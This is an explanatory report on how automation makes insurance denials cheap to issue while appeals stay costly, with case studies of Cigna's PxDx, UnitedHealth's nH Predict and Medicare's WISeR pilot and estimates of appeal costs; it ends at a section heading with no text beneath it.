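# The Cost Asymmetry Between Making Automated Decisions and Appealing Them

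## Adverse decisions, appeals and what each costs

An adverse decision refuses, withdraws or restricts something a person wants or already has, such as a payment, a benefit or an account. Insurers, government agencies and online platforms now make many of these decisions with software, so each additional one costs them very little, sometimes a few cents. The person affected, or someone acting for them, can usually appeal, which means asking for the decision to be reviewed. Appealing still takes phone calls, documents, letters and hours of work. The cost asymmetry is the gap between what one more adverse decision costs its maker and what an appeal costs the person affected.

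Suppose a patient in the United States has a $200 blood test. The doctor's office sends the insurer an electronic claim for payment, with codes for the diagnosis and the test. CAQH (2024), a healthcare industry organization that surveys insurers and medical practices about their paperwork, put the labor for this step at $3.10 for the practice and 10 cents for the insurer. The insurer's software checks the codes against its coverage rules and rejects the claim because the diagnosis is not on the list for this test. A refusal to pay a claim or approve care is called a denial. The insurer then sends the practice an electronic explanation of what it paid and did not pay, which takes another 8 cents of the insurer's labor and $2.86 of the practice's. So far, the insurer has spent about 18 cents on labor and the patient has spent nothing.

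The patient then receives the bill and, to appeal, has to work out what the denial code means, call the insurer, ask the doctor for records that show the reason for the test, and write a letter. Writing the letter is an intensive step in an already laborious process, according to *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a paper that collects coverage law, policy and medical guidance. Sending the records by mail, fax or email costs the practice $5.54 in labor and the insurer 83 cents. The insurer has to pay someone to reread the file only when the appeal comes in.

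The CAQH figures cover only the labor of each transaction. They exclude the time people spend gathering information and following up on replies, the cost of the software, the work of judging the claim itself, and the patient's time. So 18 cents is a minimum for handling the claim, and the full cost of a denial is higher by an unknown amount.

If the patient appeals, the insurer first reviews the denial itself, in what is called an internal appeal. If the insurer stands by its denial, the patient may be able to request an external review by an independent body. In both cases, the patient is claiming that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) contrasts this with what computer scientists call recourse, where people change their own circumstances, for instance by paying off a loan, to get a different decision.

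Arguments about appeals turn on three rates:

- The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal.
- The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer fully or partly reverses.
- The error rate is the share of all adverse decisions that are wrong under the rules that apply, whether or not anybody appealed.

An insurer can count appeals and reversals in its own records. But someone has to re-examine decisions that nobody contested to learn the error rate, and organizations seldom have a reason to pay for that.

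### Three degrees of automation

Automated systems differ in how much human attention a decision gets before it takes effect.

Under full automation, no person reviews a case before the system decides it. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law article on automated government, gives an example from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. A medical provider bills for twelve services where state policy generally covers ten. The system pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify the other two, and the provider can ask for a human review afterward. Citron calls this a "mixed" system because of that later review. For counting costs, it belongs under full automation, since a person reviews the claim only if the provider asks.

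When software only recommends a decision, a person still reads the case and decides. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) gives costs for a related task, deciding whether to insure a business and on what terms. Underwriters took 120 minutes on average to assess a case by hand. When an AI agent did the first assessment, the underwriter's review took 5 to 10 minutes, and the model fees were about $0.29, or $0.55 if the system also criticized its own draft. The paper values the 90 minutes saved at $60 to $75, which implies a wage of $40 to $50 an hour, so the remaining review costs roughly $3 to $8. The cost of building and running the system is extra.

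In bulk signing, software prepares a list of decisions and a person approves the whole list, perhaps without opening any of the files. A reviewer paid $150 an hour who signs 100 denials in ten minutes adds 25 cents to the cost of each.

All of these arrangements have a large fixed cost and a small marginal one. Writing the rules, buying the software and connecting it to the records is expensive, but apart from upkeep the organization pays for this once, whether it decides a thousand cases or a million. Each additional case adds a little computing and any staff time still needed. Full automation needs no staff time, and bulk signing needs only one signature for a whole list of cases. Where software only recommends a decision, the cost per case could stay well above zero as long as the person deciding actually reads the file.

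Citron doubts that human reviewers keep checking automated decisions independently. She cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for information oneself. She also notes that benefit systems in Colorado, California and Texas produced vast numbers of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalized the output. She concludes that there is little meaningful difference between a mixed system and a fully automated one. This goes somewhat further than her evidence, which shows that reviewers missed many errors but not how many they caught. Economic pressure does make her conclusion more plausible, though, because an organization can get more decisions per hour from its reviewers by having them check each one less closely.

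An organization's own description of its process is also not enough to establish whether people or the AI make the decisions. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how defendants repeatedly argue in litigation that the AI is secondary to human decision-makers. UnitedHealth, for example, maintained that its nH Predict algorithm only guided physicians, while the plaintiffs argued that it overruled them.

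Data on how widely health plans have adopted automation are easier to find than data on how much attention each decision gets. CAQH (2025) found that 98 percent of medical claims are now fully electronic, as are 40 percent of transactions for prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will cover certain care. More than half of health plans use AI in some way. Electronic submission does not mean that software makes the decision, but software cannot evaluate a faxed claim until the fax is converted to data.

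Software makes approvals as cheap as denials, which benefits patients whose requests are approved. The asymmetry arises because the cost of appealing a denial has not fallen as much.

### The burden of appealing

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided people's costs of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The patient in the blood test case bears all three. Learning costs are finding out what the denial code means, that an appeal exists, where to send it and by when. Compliance costs are the calls, the records and the letter. Psychological costs include worrying about the bill and the frustration of explaining the same thing to a fourth person on the phone. The theory is about governments, but private insurers and platforms impose the same kinds of cost.

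Administrative burden is similar to red tape, but Moynihan told the journalist Kalena Thomhave that red tape refers mainly to the rules, and burden to how people experience them. A form that one person finishes in ten minutes may be impossible for another to complete. On these grounds, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* that burdens are both a source and a consequence of inequality.

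Institutions also have some choice about who carries the burden. An agency can look up a missing record itself or tell the applicant to send it. Moynihan and colleagues argue in *Administrative burden* that the division of this work between the state and the individual is often a deliberate political choice.

### When an appeal is worth making

A simple rule ties these costs to behavior. A person appeals when

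p × V > c

where p is the chance of success as that person sees it, V is the value at stake, and c is the cost of appealing, with the whole administrative burden expressed in money.

If the patient with the $200 bill puts the chance of winning at 40 percent, the appeal is worth 0.4 × $200 = $80. Four hours of work at $25 an hour cost $100, so the patient pays the bill. An appeal would make sense if it took three hours ($75), the bill were above $250, or the chance of winning were above 50 percent.

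Suppose the insurer issues 10,000 such denials and the patients' guess is accurate, so that 40 percent of the denials are wrong and a reviewer would reverse exactly those. If nobody appeals, the insurer keeps $800,000 that it owed to 4,000 people, whether or not anyone there planned it that way. Handling the 10,000 claims costs the insurer $1,800, at 18 cents of labor each. Every patient has still chosen sensibly, because if all 10,000 had appealed, they would have spent $1 million worth of time to recover the $800,000.

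Some people do appeal, because appealing is easier for some people and in some cases. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients have appealed before and need only two hours, or $50 of their time, to do it again. They appeal and 200 win. The insurer records an appeal rate of 5 percent and an overturn rate of 40 percent, and 3,800 wrong denials still stand.

In that version the overturn rate happens to equal the error rate because the 500 have cases like everyone else's. Suppose instead that the 500 need the usual four hours to appeal, but their denials contain obvious errors that give them a 90 percent chance of winning, while the other 9,500 patients have a 10 percent chance. The 500 appeal, since their expected gain is 0.9 × $200, or $180, and 450 win. The appeal rate is again 5 percent and the overturn rate is 90 percent, but only 14 percent of the denials were wrong (450 plus 950, out of 10,000).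 Because of this selection into appeal, the appealed cases are not a random sample of all cases, and their overturn rate is not the error rate.

The rule is crude. Some people appeal out of anger or principle even when the calculation suggests they shouldn't, and someone waiting for treatment has more than money at stake. The weakest term is probably p, because people have to guess it, often from a short and unhelpful notice. A notice may contain enough information to start a review but far too little to win one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between a triggering standard and an overturn standard. Some appeal bodies have no clear criteria for success. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts this as a "contestation failure", a structural barrier to any meaningful challenge, even where an appeal formally exists. p is effectively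 zero for people who have never heard of the appeal.

Property tax provides a rough check on the role of V. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of home assessments in Cook County, Illinois, found that appeals and owners' gains from them rise steeply with property value. The rule predicts this if the paperwork is about the same for a large house as for a small one. But owners of expensive homes may also find it easier to hire someone to file for them, which lowers c. The pattern alone cannot separate these two explanations.

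People will put up with a great deal to contest a decision when the stakes are very high. Citron describes a man whom a federal database wrongly matched to a $206,000 child-support debt. He and his attorney needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office of the mistake, an effort few people would make over a blood test.

### Where the concern came from

Governments automated in large part to save money. Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 percent after automating public benefits, and Texas expected to shed 60 percent of its eligibility workers within two years. Citron collected these figures in 2008, along with the failures that followed. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, one of which denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and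 asset limits that no law authorized. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Citron argued that bad notices discourage some people from seeking a hearing and make the hearings that do take place much less valuable.

Citron's legal argument concerned due process, the constitutional requirement that government give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something important from them. To decide how much procedure a person is due, US courts use the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest and the risk of error against the cost of more procedure. The test suits hearings that each cost about the same. With software, most of the cost comes at the start. Hiring an expert to examine a benefits system's code is very expensive, but the finding can correct every case the same faulty rule affected.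 In a single hearing, that expense looks absurd next to one person's food stamps, and Citron expected courts to refuse it. The patient with the $200 bill has a similar problem, since one faulty rule can produce thousands of denials while each person who contests it bears the cost alone.

In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended this concern to automated systems that score and rank people, and called for meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. Much of the later research and regulation focused on making systems explain their decisions. *Beyond Explanation* finds far less work on whether people can obtain evidence, a forum with clear standards, and a remedy. A patient who knows why an insurer refused to pay still has to obtain the records and write the appeal letter.

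## How automated review makes a health insurance denial cheap to issue

Denying a claim on medical grounds used to be expensive for insurers too. Staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it, and a doctor employed by the insurer as a medical director decided whether the care had been medically necessary. Former executives of Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore made more sense than questioning the bill.

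Software has since made it cheaper to question care at every stage. Cigna's PxDx checked bills after patients had received care. During care, nH Predict, a tool UnitedHealth has used, forecasts how long the patient will need it. Since January 2026, contractors in a federal pilot called WISeR have used AI to review some treatments before patients get them.

### PxDx and the small claim

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who had spent decades finding savings for insurers and private equity firms, developed PxDx with his team after Cigna recruited him in 2010. The name is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." ProPublica and another news outlet, The Capitol Forum, described the system in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. It worked like this:

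1. The doctor's office sent a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. The software compared the pair with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted that procedure.
3. If the pair matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
4. If it did not, the software added the claim to a batch of proposed denials, and a medical director signed the batch electronically.
5. The patient got a letter, signed by the medical director, stating that the care was not medically necessary.

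A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used its PxDx review system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, which at $150 an hour would cost $15,000, or 5 cents per denial. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the system's denial rate is unknown.

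The low cost also changed which claims were worth denying. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Its officials estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 apiece, denying those claims by hand would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would have saved. Cigna added the test, although the officials had acknowledged in their presentation that patients would have "a negative customer experience" and might pay more themselves.

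An insurer that considers only its own money gains from a denial when

V × (1 − a × w) > d + a × r

where V is the amount of the claim, a is the appeal rate, w is the overturn rate, d is the cost of issuing the denial and r is the cost of handling an appeal. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that half of those appeals succeed and that each costs the insurer $200 to handle. On a $200 claim, the insurer can then expect to keep $195 and spend $10 on appeals. If issuing the denial costs $250, the insurer loses $65. If it costs 5 cents, the insurer gains about $185.

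This formula doesn't directly account for whether the denial was correct. A wrong denial costs the insurer more than a correct one only if the patient is more likely to appeal it and win. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it would make sense to deny everything and see which denials people appealed. Insurers have reasons not to go that far, because they also have to worry about regulators, lawsuits and the employers who buy their plans.

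The reporters' main example was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On internal appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an external reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. This single case is little evidence of how often PxDx was wrong, but it shows how a mismatch between two codes can lead to a denial of reasonable care.

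Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said that PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings and that it denied nobody care, because the review came after the service. Howrigon doubted this explanation because Cigna had been paying these claims before. Muney defended the savings, saying that when unneeded care goes unpaid, health costs fall and everyone benefits, including insurers.

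Cigna also disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each set out their case. Cigna said that a medical director could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The doctor does not read the patient's medical records in either this account or the former employees' account. The remaining dispute is over how long the doctor looked and whether checking codes against a policy amounts to a medical review.

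The patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, they could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let them proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, which is the obligation to run a health plan in its members' interest. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

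One plaintiff withdrew all claims in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on August 12, leaving two of the original six. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, the parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026, to file for class certification, which would allow them to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. The California court had not yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

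### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that contract with the government to provide Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. When a member leaves the hospital for a skilled nursing facility, the plan pays for the stay only while the member needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere, so someone has to keep deciding whether the stay should continue. The company naviHealth has made these decisions for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

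UnitedHealth Group (2026) describes the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. nH Predict uses the outcomes of similar past patients to estimate how much function a new patient will regain, how long they will stay, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and where they will probably go next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help plan the discharge and set dates for reviewing coverage. On each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical director can deny coverage. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

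This is much more human attention than a PxDx claim received, so a denial must cost more than a few cents. UnitedHealth maintains that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for caregivers and that the lawsuit against the company has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

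A forecast could affect who loses coverage even if no medical director relies on it, because it helps determine when coordinators review a case. Reviewing more patients earlier in their recovery gives medical directors more chances to end coverage. Pressure on the coordinators would strengthen this effect. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Potter's account draws on earlier reporting on internal company documents.

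The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a March ruling on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, cites an October 2024 majority staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the *Order*, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the software, so the increase does not show the effect of the forecasts alone. It also does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

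The best-known figure about nH Predict is a "90% error rate," which was circulating on social media again in September 2026. Potter traces it to the November 2023 complaint in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. The figure is therefore an overturn rate, and no court has yet found it to be accurate. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would stand without a second review.

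Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and the family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs blame the algorithm for the cutoff, but UnitedHealth disputes this.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the lawsuit because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Like the surviving claims against Cigna, they concern how the company made decisions, so even a clear win for the plaintiffs might not reveal the error rate.

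The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce records on how it evaluated and paid the employees who make recommendations about care. It does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules. The magistrate judge left for later in the case the central question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

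*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the class certification motion and an approximate trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. But in September the court pushed back the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026), told both sides to propose changes to the remaining dates. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists another scheduling order on September 18, so the later deadlines may have moved. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

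### WISeR and the contractor's share

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has seldom required prior authorization. Potter puts the number of reviews in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. A pilot called WISeR is an attempt to bring more of these reviews into the traditional program. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history. The pilot runs from 2026 through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) that the pilot aims to reduce fraud, abuse and waste, including low-value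 care.

Before providing one of the covered services, a doctor can send a request to a private contractor. The contractor uses AI to help evaluate the request and is supposed to answer within 72 hours. The agency requires a qualified clinician to review every denial. A doctor who does not ask in advance can face a review before Medicare pays. The digital rights group EFF, which sued for records about the program, points out that the public still knows little about the AI systems.

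According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the doctor cannot appeal a refused request until they have performed the service and submitted a claim. They must do the work after being warned that Medicare may not pay for it. If the doctor decides not to take that risk, the patient goes without the treatment and there is no claim to appeal, while the contractor has only had to review a request.

Contractors also receive a percentage of Medicare's savings from avoided care, according to the National Law Review's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* (2025). They get nothing for a denial that an appeal reverses. CMS says it guards against bad denials by scoring contractors on accuracy and speed. The agency can cut their pay, demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove them from the program. But EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that low scores reduce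 payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

Suppose a contractor correctly denies 100 requests of equal value and wrongly denies 20 more. Even with the full 10 percent penalty, it earns 0.9 × 120, or 108 units, compared with 100 if it had made only the correct denials. It would end up worse off only if at least 9 of the 20 wrong denials were reversed on appeal. The threat of removal could still keep contractors careful, but that depends on the agency noticing the errors. According to DLA Piper, Medicare has tried something like this before, with audits that paid contractors contingency fees and led to denials and a significant backlog of appeals.

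The early results come mostly from about 1,000 pages of agency records that EFF obtained. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One, Virtix, denied more than it approved, and the agency required it to submit a corrective action plan. These numbers are high, but they don't measure how many denials were wrong. The agency presumably expected some denials, since it chose services it suspected of overuse.

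The evidence of delay is stronger. Contractors missed the 72-hour target for many requests in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients in severe pain waiting weeks for an answer, though their comments came from a feedback form, which people with complaints are more likely to fill in. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, which uses data from 16 hospitals in Washington State, also found longer waits.

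Some of this resulted from the rushed start. About a month before launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned the agency that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The agency kept the launch date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Medicare would have paid for any unnecessary treatments, but no patient would have lost care because of a software fault.

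A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the program, and the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that a determination by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has created another way to end it. But EFF found a June 2025 planning document in which the agency considered adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

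### What insurers use AI for

PxDx was a lookup list and did not need what people would now call AI. Insurers have since adopted more capable tools, but there is little public information about what they do. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that 84 percent of them were using AI for some operational purpose.

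That figure often comes up in arguments about denials, but an insurer that used AI only to detect fraud or market its plans would count toward it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) gives narrower results. Thirty-seven percent of the insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44 percent for processing claims, and 56 percent somewhere in utilization management, the general name for checking whether care is appropriate and covered. None of these percentages measures how many insurers let software recommend a denial. That number is harder to find out because fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

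Mello and colleagues think AI could benefit patients by approving clearly allowable requests at once and by helping doctors' offices submit complete requests and decide which denials to appeal. Incomplete requests are a particular problem because insurers usually cannot see the medical record and must rely on summaries, often written by office staff without clinical training.

They also describe several ways in which AI could make wrongful denials more common. A tool trained on an insurer's past decisions learns to repeat the mistakes in them. A tool that estimates when a patient can safely go home may have no data on whether anyone is there to help. When AI prepares the case summary, the human reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. An insurer with a very large number of tools, such as one that has about 1,000, cannot watch them all closely. So far there is little concrete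 evidence on whether AI has made insurers' decisions better or worse overall. Mello said that insurers complain of being unfairly vilified but have not released the data that would back them up.

### Why approvals are safer to automate than denials

Medicare Advantage plans approved over 93 percent of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. Most of the work software could save is therefore in approvals, where mistakes have different consequences than they do in denials.

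An insurer pays for any claim its software wrongly approves, so it has a financial reason to find the mistake and correct the rule, as well as the records and staff to do so. If the software wrongly denies a claim, the patient bears the loss, and the insurer may never learn of the error unless the patient appeals. The insurer can therefore expect to hear more about wrongful approvals than wrongful denials, even if it wants to avoid both.

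Approving a request and denying it require different evidence. A coverage rule usually lists circumstances in which care is justified. If a request meets one of them, software can approve it without knowing anything else about the patient. If it meets none, the care may still be necessary for a reason that the form leaves out or the rule does not cover. Ruling that out takes someone who can read the medical record or call the doctor. This is partly why many states require a clinician to review medical denials.

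Wrongful approvals raise premiums, and some unnecessary procedures injure patients. Approvals are also hard to automate on their own, because any program that approves the easy cases leaves others it did not approve. Cigna describes PxDx as a tool for faster approvals, which is accurate for claims that matched the list. Denials became so cheap because of how the claims that did not match were handled. An insurer could have used the time it saved on matching claims to read the files of the rest.

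Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses harder cases without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny. They acknowledge that this would save less time. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, about 500 times as much as a 1.2-second review.

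## What an appeal costs and whom the cost stops

Suppose the patient with the $200 blood test has a marketplace plan, the kind of insurance that Americans buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. HealthCare.gov, the federal website for these plans, gives the steps and deadlines in two guides, *Internal appeals* and *External Review*. An appeal that goes the whole way works like this:

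1. Once the claim arrives, the insurer has 30 days to send a written denial. According to HHS's *Coverage Appeals Assister Job Aid* (2022), a federal guide for people who help patients appeal, the notice must explain the codes, the reason for the denial, any standard the insurer applied and how to appeal.
2. The patient gathers evidence, such as the denial itself, a letter from the doctor, and notes of every phone call with the date, the time, and the name and title of whoever answered.
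3. Within 180 days of getting the notice, the patient sends this to the insurer and asks for an internal appeal.
4. The insurer has 60 days to decide, or 30 if the patient has not yet had the care.
5. If the insurer stands by the denial, the patient has four months to request an external review in writing. In the review process run by the federal government, the insurer must then send its file to the reviewer within five business days, according to CMS's *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage*.
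6. The reviewer has 45 days to decide, and the insurer must accept the result. The review costs the patient at most $25 and is often free.

Even a patient who filed each request on the day the previous answer came could wait 105 days for the $200. In urgent cases, the patient can ask for both reviews at once and should have an answer within four business days.

Many denials never qualify for step 5, external review, which is mainly for denials that involve medical judgment or treatment the insurer considers experimental. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a June 2026 report from the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, cites a study in which denials for lack of medical necessity made up 5 percent of all denials. The patient can take the case to an independent reviewer if the insurer calls the blood test medically unnecessary, but if the insurer says the plan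 excludes the test, the internal appeal may be the last review available without a lawsuit.

A member of a Medicare Advantage plan has only 65 days to start an appeal, but does less work than a marketplace patient to get an independent opinion. According to Medicare's guide *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, the plan has 30 days to reconsider a refusal to approve care, 60 days if the dispute is over payment, and 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the member. If the plan still refuses, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer, so the member doesn't have to decide whether to go on after losing once, as marketplace patients do.

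Members who keep losing have three more levels of appeal. A judge can hear the case if at least $200 is at stake, then the Medicare Appeals Council can review it, and a federal court can take it if the amount is at least $1,960. The judge and the Council have no statutory deadline, according to CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart*.

When a plan wants to stop paying for care already under way, members use a separate, faster appeal process. The nursing facility gives the patient a notice, and the patient can ask an independent Medicare contractor to review the decision. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes the case of Mrs. S, an 82-year-old in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis who broke her leg falling from her wheelchair. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks of therapy in a skilled nursing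 facility. The first notice came after seven days. She appealed that one and five more over the next six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week gathering medical information, talking to the people treating her, and calling the plan and the reviewer. After the last denial she gave up and left the facility. Her pressure wounds got worse, and surgeons had to amputate her leg.

Lipschutz works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which wants stricter rules, so the case is probably much worse than usual. But repeated notices are not rare. Acentra Health, which reviews these appeals in 29 states, found that plans repeated 27 percent of their notices during the same stay. Its reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77 percent of the repeat appeals, and one patient got 12 notices after winning earlier appeals. Winning gave these patients only some more days of care before they had to appeal again.

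Since January 2025, a plan that tries again after losing an appeal has had to explain what has changed in the patient's condition. Lipschutz takes Acentra's findings as a sign that plans are not giving this rule enough attention. That may be right, but two-thirds of the period the data cover, May 2024 to April 2025, came before the rule took effect.

### What each side spends

Good figures on patients' time are scarce. Mrs. S's six weeks come to about 120 hours, or $3,000 at the $25 an hour assumed for the blood test patient, which is 30 times the $100 that patient would spend.

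More is known about doctors, mostly from their own association, the American Medical Association (AMA). In December 2025, it surveyed 1,000 practicing physicians. On average, they completed 40 prior authorization requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026). That is about 20 minutes per request. The average includes requests that insurers approved without dispute, so an appeal with a letter and records presumably takes longer, unless the practice has an AI tool to draft it.

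The US Department of Labor has estimated that an hour of this kind of work costs $64.46 if a medical secretary does it and $208.88 if a physician does, based on 2024 labor costs. At those rates, 20 minutes costs about $21 of a secretary's time or $70 of a physician's.

Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion* puts hospitals' average cost of fighting a denied claim at $57.23 in 2023, up from $43.84 a year earlier. Most of it is labor. The hospitals went through an average of three rounds of review, each lasting 45 to 60 days, so they could wait up to six months for their money. The cost per claim is plausible, although Premier sells hospitals software for avoiding denials and its survey was voluntary, covering 280 hospitals. The $25.7 billion in the title is much weaker, because Premier multiplied $57.23 by an estimated 450 million denials a year, which assumes that hospitals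 and doctors fought every denial at that cost.

The insurer's cost is the hardest to estimate. Premier gives a range of $40 to $50 per claim but cites no source. The Department of Labor's *Affordable Care Act Internal Claims and Appeals and External Review Procedures* estimates that an employer plan needs up to 20 minutes of a physician's time, or about $70, to draft its response to an external review, and five minutes of a secretary's time, or about $5, for a notice in an internal appeal. The department's estimates cover only the paperwork that the Affordable Care Act added, not the work of reconsidering the claim.

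If these numbers are roughly right, an insurer and a hospital spend similar amounts on each appeal. The insurer has an advantage because it pays only for the denials somebody contests. If 5 percent of patients appeal, as Cigna expected for PxDx, a $50 appeal adds only $2.50 to the average cost of a denial.

Small claims are the least worth fighting. Premier reports that about 70 percent of denials end in payment. At that rate, a hospital that spends $57.23 disputing a denial can expect to lose money on any claim below about $82, though a simple claim may cost less than average to contest. League, Shepard and Wagner (2026), in *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, also found that insurers in Massachusetts denied cheap, routine services such as blood draws and lab tests more often than expensive procedures from 2013 to 2020.

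Much of League and colleagues' data can be explained by doctors' offices not tailoring their bills to each insurer's rules, without assuming that insurers deliberately deny claims nobody will fight for. Twenty-eight percent of the denied items were for procedures that the insurer turned down more than 80 percent of the time. The denial rate also rose by about 5 percentage points when patients changed insurers, largely because the doctor had billed the old one.

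League and colleagues conclude that patients bear relatively little of the cost of denied claims, since the provider usually resubmits the claim, appeals or absorbs the loss. The patient may only get a confusing statement in the mail. The blood test example, where the patient gets the bill and has to do the work of appealing, is therefore not the usual case. The asymmetry matters most to patients when the provider passes the bill on to them or the denial comes before the care.

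### Who gives up

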